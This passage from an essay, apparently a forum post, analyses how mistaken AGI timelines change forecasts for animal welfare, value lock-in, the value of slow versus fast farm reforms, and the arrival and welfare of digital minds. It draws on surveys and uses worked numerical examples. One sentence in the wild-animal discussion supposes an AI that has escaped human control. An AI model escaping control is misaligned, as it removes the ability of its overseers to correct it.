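If half of the 30% came from long timelines, someone who shared Dickens's other views but learned that AI was coming soon would lower the 70% to 65%. If she also ruled out a pause, only the easy worlds would remain and her estimate would fall to 50%.

### Why animals might do well anyway

The case against the pessimists is mostly economic. Erich Grunewald argued in the discussion thread that people's values toward animals have improved over time, but that cheaper factory farming did more harm than the better values did good. He expects this to reverse, because animal meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier, while its substitutes have a lot of room. Another participant added that when almost everything is cheap, outcomes depend on what people ultimately want, and more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer. *Animals will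 be ok if humans are ok* similarly argues that even 1% of an enormous fortune would be a large sum to spend on animals.

These arguments are stronger for farmed animals than for wild ones, and they assume that people adopt the substitutes. Hannah McKay of the research group Rethink Priorities argued that meat grown from cells would still face regulators, politicians and reluctant consumers after AGI had solved the technical problems. AGI would have to overcome all of these obstacles. If there are three, and it has a 70% chance of overcoming each independently, the chance that it overcomes all three is 34%.

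Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, pointed out that the debate statement has two readings. The first is that the same work that makes AGI safe for people also helps animals, which he doubted. The second is about what we should expect for animals once we learn that AGI went well for people. He was more hopeful about this, because such a world would probably have grown rich and moved away from factory farming. P(W | H) in the formula matches the second reading. Like the risk given a late arrival, it describes what to expect after learning that an event happened, and it may be a bad guide to the effect of causing that event.

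A forecast can also put a high probability on a good outcome and still be bad on average. Jo_, a participant who works in animal welfare, thought that AGI would improve things for animals in most futures. But he feared that people with a human-friendly AGI might fill other planets with wildlife. If most wild animals have bad lives, even a small chance of this happening could outweigh everything else. He put the chance at 0.1% or less if an AI had escaped human control, and at least ten times higher with a human-friendly AGI.

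### If AGI preserves the values it finds

*Value lock-in* happens when AI systems or institutions preserve the values of a particular moment for a very long time. Several participants in the debate thought this was the main danger for animals, since it would end the slow widening of moral concern that advocates rely on. Advocates would also have only until such AI arrives to change the values that get locked in.

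How much the date matters then depends on the probability of lock-in. Let L be that probability, v(t) the chance that people's values at arrival date t are good enough for animals, and g the chance of a good outcome if values remain free to change. Given that AGI goes well for people,

P(W | H, t) = L × v(t) + (1 − L) × g

As an invented example, suppose L is 60%, g is 55%, and v rises from 10% in 2030 to 25% in 2045. The chance of a good outcome for animals is then 28% if AGI arrives in 2030 and 37% if it arrives in 2045. The nine-point difference is L times the change in v, so someone who thinks lock-in is impossible (L = 0) would expect the change in v to have no effect.

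Values could also get worse before they get better. One debater, Dylan Richardson, noted that meat consumption is growing in developing countries. If Grunewald is right that cheap substitutes will eventually allow better values to prevail, the worst time for lock-in might be shortly before that happens. Delaying lock-in from 2030 to 2035 could then hurt animals, while delaying it to 2050 could help them.

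Laws could become permanent along with values. *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) gives the example of the US Department of Agriculture, which is instructed to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems enforced such a rule indefinitely, farms could keep raising animals after people had stopped eating them.

The deadline might also differ from the date of AGI. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* suggests that the last chance to influence the far future could come when AI takes over the training of better AI, because each generation of AI would then pass on its character to the next. A forecaster who accepts this should use her date for automated AI research, which may be earlier or later than her date for AGI.

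Eckerström Liedholm's list of things that would change his 30% estimate begins with a seriously wrong timeline. He doesn't say how much the estimate would change, but he regards roughly five to 25 years as little time to make AGI care about animals. This suggests that moving AGI from ten years away to fifteen gives him only a weak reason to revise. The estimate should fall if AGI is less than two years away. It should rise if AGI arrives in the 2060s, provided that people's concern for animals grows in the meantime.

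### Reforms that may come too late

Timelines also affect what animal advocates do now. Lizka and West, who spent about two days on their review, think that little about the world will be the same by around 2035. A restaurant chain that has promised to buy only cage-free eggs may no longer exist by then, and the egg industry may not either. They recommend counting only the benefits a reform brings before AI transforms the world, unless there is a specific reason to expect the reform to survive.

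The length of time a reform is expected to stay relevant can change its estimated value a great deal. An analysis of the charity Anima International's work in Poland assumed that corporate promises would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West's alternative gives nine. They also mention a simple penalty of 10% a year, under which a reform that takes six years to come into force has a 53% chance of still being relevant when it does.

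The forum writer Hazo followed this up with *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, a rough survey of how quickly different reforms reach animals.

| Change | Time before animals benefit |
|---|---|
| Machines that stun animals before slaughter | Almost none once installed |
| Lower demand for beef | 18–22 months, because the cattle are already alive |
| Cage-free barns for hens | Months to years of building |
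| Slower-growing breeds of chicken | Years, to breed several generations of parent stock |
| New laws | Usually years, often with a further phase-in period |
| Meat grown from cells | Probably too long to matter on short timelines |

A commenter who works on corporate campaigns thought some of these times were too long. Companies have already built up parent stock for the slower-growing chickens, so expansion now takes a year or two. Farmers can also convert a barn quickly if its hens are near the end of their lives.

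Which of two reforms saves more animals can depend on how soon farming becomes irrelevant. In West's example from the comments, one reform saves four animals a year for as long as farming lasts, and another saves five a year but only for ten years. If farming becomes irrelevant in 20 years, the first saves 80 animals and the second saves 50. If it becomes irrelevant in ten, the first saves 40 and the second still saves 50.

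Another commenter replied that even a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe leaves a 70% chance that slow reforms bring benefits. That doesn't answer Lizka and West, because AI could make a reform irrelevant without any catastrophe, for example by making farms unprofitable.

A better reply is that slow reforms were already risky, even without AI. A reform that takes 15 years might need five things to hold throughout, such as steady funding and a stable government. If each has a 97% chance of lasting another year, the chance that all five last is 10%, while for a reform that takes two years it is 74%, about seven times as high. Adding Lizka and West's penalty of 10% a year for AI widens the gap by another factor of four. AI therefore matters, but a slow reform that was worth funding before the penalty might still be worth funding after it, if it would help enough animals. A reform with a 10% chance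 of working has a higher expected benefit than one with a 50% chance if its benefits are more than five times as large.

### One reform before and after a miss

A missed timeline changes these comparisons. In an invented example, an animal charity at the start of 2027 expects transformative AI to arrive at the start of 2028 (30% probability), 2029 (40%), 2030 (25%) or 2040 (5%), so its median is 2029. It can choose between a slow reform that takes effect in six years and a fast one that takes effect in one year but does a third as much good per year. Following Lizka and West, it assigns no value to anything that happens after the AI arrives.

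The slow reform would start to help animals in 2033, so it helps only if AI does not arrive until 2040. That has a 5% chance and would give the reform seven years of full benefit, for an expected value of 0.35 years. The fast reform has an expected value of 0.5 years, so the charity chooses it.

AI has not arrived by the start of 2031, an outcome the charity had given a 5% chance. The charity decides its timeline was too narrow and adopts a new one, with a 25% chance of arrival in 2033, 50% in 2036 and 25% in 2045. The table shows the value of each reform if the charity starts it at that point.

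| | Started in 2027, AI centered on 2029 | Started in 2031, AI centered on 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reform (six years, full benefit) | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Fast reform (one year, a third of the benefit) | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The slow reform is now worth nearly six times as much as before and ranks slightly above the fast one. If the charity had begun it in 2027, it would now be two years from taking effect and worth 4.5 years of benefit on the new timeline. By waiting, the charity has lost more than half of that benefit.

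The charity's error came less from its median than from giving too little probability to later years. If it had moved ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2040, its median would still have been 2029, but the slow reform would have been worth 1.05 and the fast one 0.87. Anyone who plans around a single year, or around a timeline that gives the later decades almost no probability, will undervalue slow reforms.

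AI could also arrive sooner than the new timeline predicts. If it arrived in 2033, a slow reform begun in 2031 would never take effect, while the fast one would have delivered a year of its smaller benefit. A charity that can afford to fund both has some protection whether AI arrives earlier or later than expected.

The results also depend heavily on the assumption that benefits stop when AI arrives. If a reform in force at that point had a 5% chance of lasting another century, the slow reform begun in 2031 would gain 1.25 years, more than half its value in the table. Lizka and West would object that long-run effects are about as likely to be harmful as helpful, so a small chance of a huge benefit shouldn't count unless someone can explain why benefit is more likely than harm.

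### When experts expect digital minds

Most of the beings that AGI affects might not be animals. Eckerström Liedholm notes that simulated minds, which are neither human nor animal, could end up accounting for almost all experiences. The best source on when they might exist is *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people with no specific expertise. They asked respondents to count only systems that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

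The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The median probability that one would exist rose from 4.5% by 2025 to 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, then more slowly to 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The 50% for 2050 allows for the possibility that digital minds are never created. If one is eventually created, the median date is about 2038, when the probability reaches 36.5% (half of 73%), assuming it rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2040.

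The respondents probably took digital minds more seriously than most experts do. Caviola and Saad recruited many of them through research groups on the subject, and most reported some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities. For 2040, the median estimate was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15% among the seven forecasters. However, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found similar dates in a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimates for AI with subjective experience were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

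Caviola and Saad also asked whether digital minds would come before AGI, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median probability was 27.5%, and 89% of respondents judged it unlikely. The remaining 72.5% includes the possibility that digital minds never exist. A respondent who gave the median answers, 73% that digital minds ever exist and 27.5% that they come before AGI, would put the chance that they exist but don't come before AGI at 45.5%. That respondent would expect digital minds to come before AGI in about 38% of the futures in which they exist.

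### What an error in the AGI date would do

Some respondents expected AGI to make digital minds much easier to create, so if AGI came ten years later than they thought, part of their forecast for digital minds should move later too. The size of that part can't be determined from the survey, because Caviola and Saad didn't ask for AGI dates. As an illustration, the last column of the next table adds ten years only to the scenarios in which digital minds don't come before AGI. These make up about 62% of the total, and the column assumes that this share is the same in every period.

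| Digital minds by | Survey median | Everything ten years later | 62% of it ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| 2100 | 65% | 62% | 63% |

As with forecasts of catastrophe, an error in the AGI date most affects forecasts with near deadlines. If AGI instead came five years sooner than the respondents expected, the same method would raise the probability of digital minds by 2030 from 20% to about 26%.

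When an AGI forecast is wrong, the cause of the error could matter more than its size. Several respondents thought that training AI on long tasks in complex environments might produce both AGI and consciousness. If AGI is late because that kind of training works badly, digital minds should be late too. But they needn't be late if the only cause is that robots are hard to build, since a mind probably doesn't require a body.

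Forecasts of whether AGI or digital minds will come first are especially sensitive to the expected date of AGI. Caviola and Saad suggest that respondents may have put AGI first because they were confident it would come soon and unsure about digital minds, rather than because they thought digital minds need AGI. A forecaster who reasons this way and moves her AGI date from 2030 to 2045, without changing her timeline for digital minds, has to raise her probability that digital minds come first.

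An earlier AGI could even lower the chance that digital minds ever exist. When respondents explained their timelines, they cited a catastrophe before the first digital mind far more often than any other obstacle. If a respondent's 73% estimate that digital minds will ever exist allowed for a 15% chance of such a catastrophe, her estimate without it would be 86% (0.73 / 0.85). If she doubled the chance of catastrophe to 30% because AGI now looked closer and more dangerous, her 73% would fall to 60%, even as her probability of digital minds by 2030 rose.

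Forecasts of digital minds are also harder to correct than forecasts of AGI, because no agreed test shows whether a system has experiences. People will argue about whether a system is AGI, but they can test what it does. The median of 4.5% by 2025 allows for the possibility that digital minds existed when the survey took place. Suppose someone held the median views of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If she knew that no digital minds had appeared by the end of 2030, she should lower her probability for 2040 to 25%, because (40 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 25%. Without an agreed test, she may never know whether to make that revision. One respondent worried that people keep raising the standard for consciousness as AI improves. The respondent recalled that people expected digital minds to come before AGI until today's language models appeared, and now expect the opposite, perhaps without good reason.

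### How many there would be, and how they would fare

Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds will exist, when, and whether they will come before or after AGI, without telling respondents to assume a creation date. For the questions about how many digital minds there will be and how they will live, respondents were told to assume, even if they thought it unlikely, that the first one is a machine-learning system created in or before 2040. Their median probability that any digital mind would exist by then was only 40%.

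On that assumption, the median respondent expected the total welfare capacity of digital minds to match that of 1,000 humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. *Welfare capacity* here means how much they can be benefited or harmed, so a few minds with very intense experiences could count for as much as many ordinary ones. A minority expected much slower growth, which raised the mean time to match a billion humans to 89 years, excluding respondents who answered "never".

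A forecast for a particular year has to combine these answers with the creation date. A forecaster who held the median views would give a 40% chance of a first digital mind by 2040 and, if that happened, at least a 50% chance of reaching the billion-human level within five years. Her probability of reaching that level by 2045 would therefore be at least 20%. If AGI's delay made her whole timeline for digital minds ten years later, her probability of creation by 2040 would fall to 20% and the minimum for 2045 to 10%.

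A forecaster can't safely apply growth rates estimated for a first digital mind in 2040 to one created in 2060. One respondent noted that if the first is created by 2040, digital minds are presumably easy to make, so more will follow quickly. A first digital mind in 2060 would suggest that they are hard to make, which points to slower growth. But the world would also have far more computing power by then, and respondents thought spare computing power was one of the main reasons numbers could grow fast. It is unclear which effect is larger.

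Of the 67 respondents, 52 rated how they expected digital minds that exist ten years after the first one to fare overall, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and about 20% of respondents expected a negative result. Optimists thought that companies would design digital minds to enjoy their work, partly because contented ones might be more productive. Pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and some thought that training itself could involve intense suffering.

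Since all 52 respondents assumed a first digital mind by 2040, their answers can't show whether a later one would fare better. Caviola and Saad came closer to testing this when they asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. The answers were mixed but leaned slightly toward good. Supporters wanted time to prepare, while opponents feared that the stakes would be higher by the time digital minds arrived, perhaps because AGI would already exist and the number of digital minds could grow faster.

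An error in the AGI date can therefore also affect how prepared people are for digital minds. If AGI comes in 2045 instead of 2030 and digital minds still appear in the 2030s, people will meet the first ones while only relatively few can be made, and will have some years to learn how to treat them. If digital minds arrive only with AGI, people will have more time to write protections in advance, but no experience with the minds they are trying to protect.
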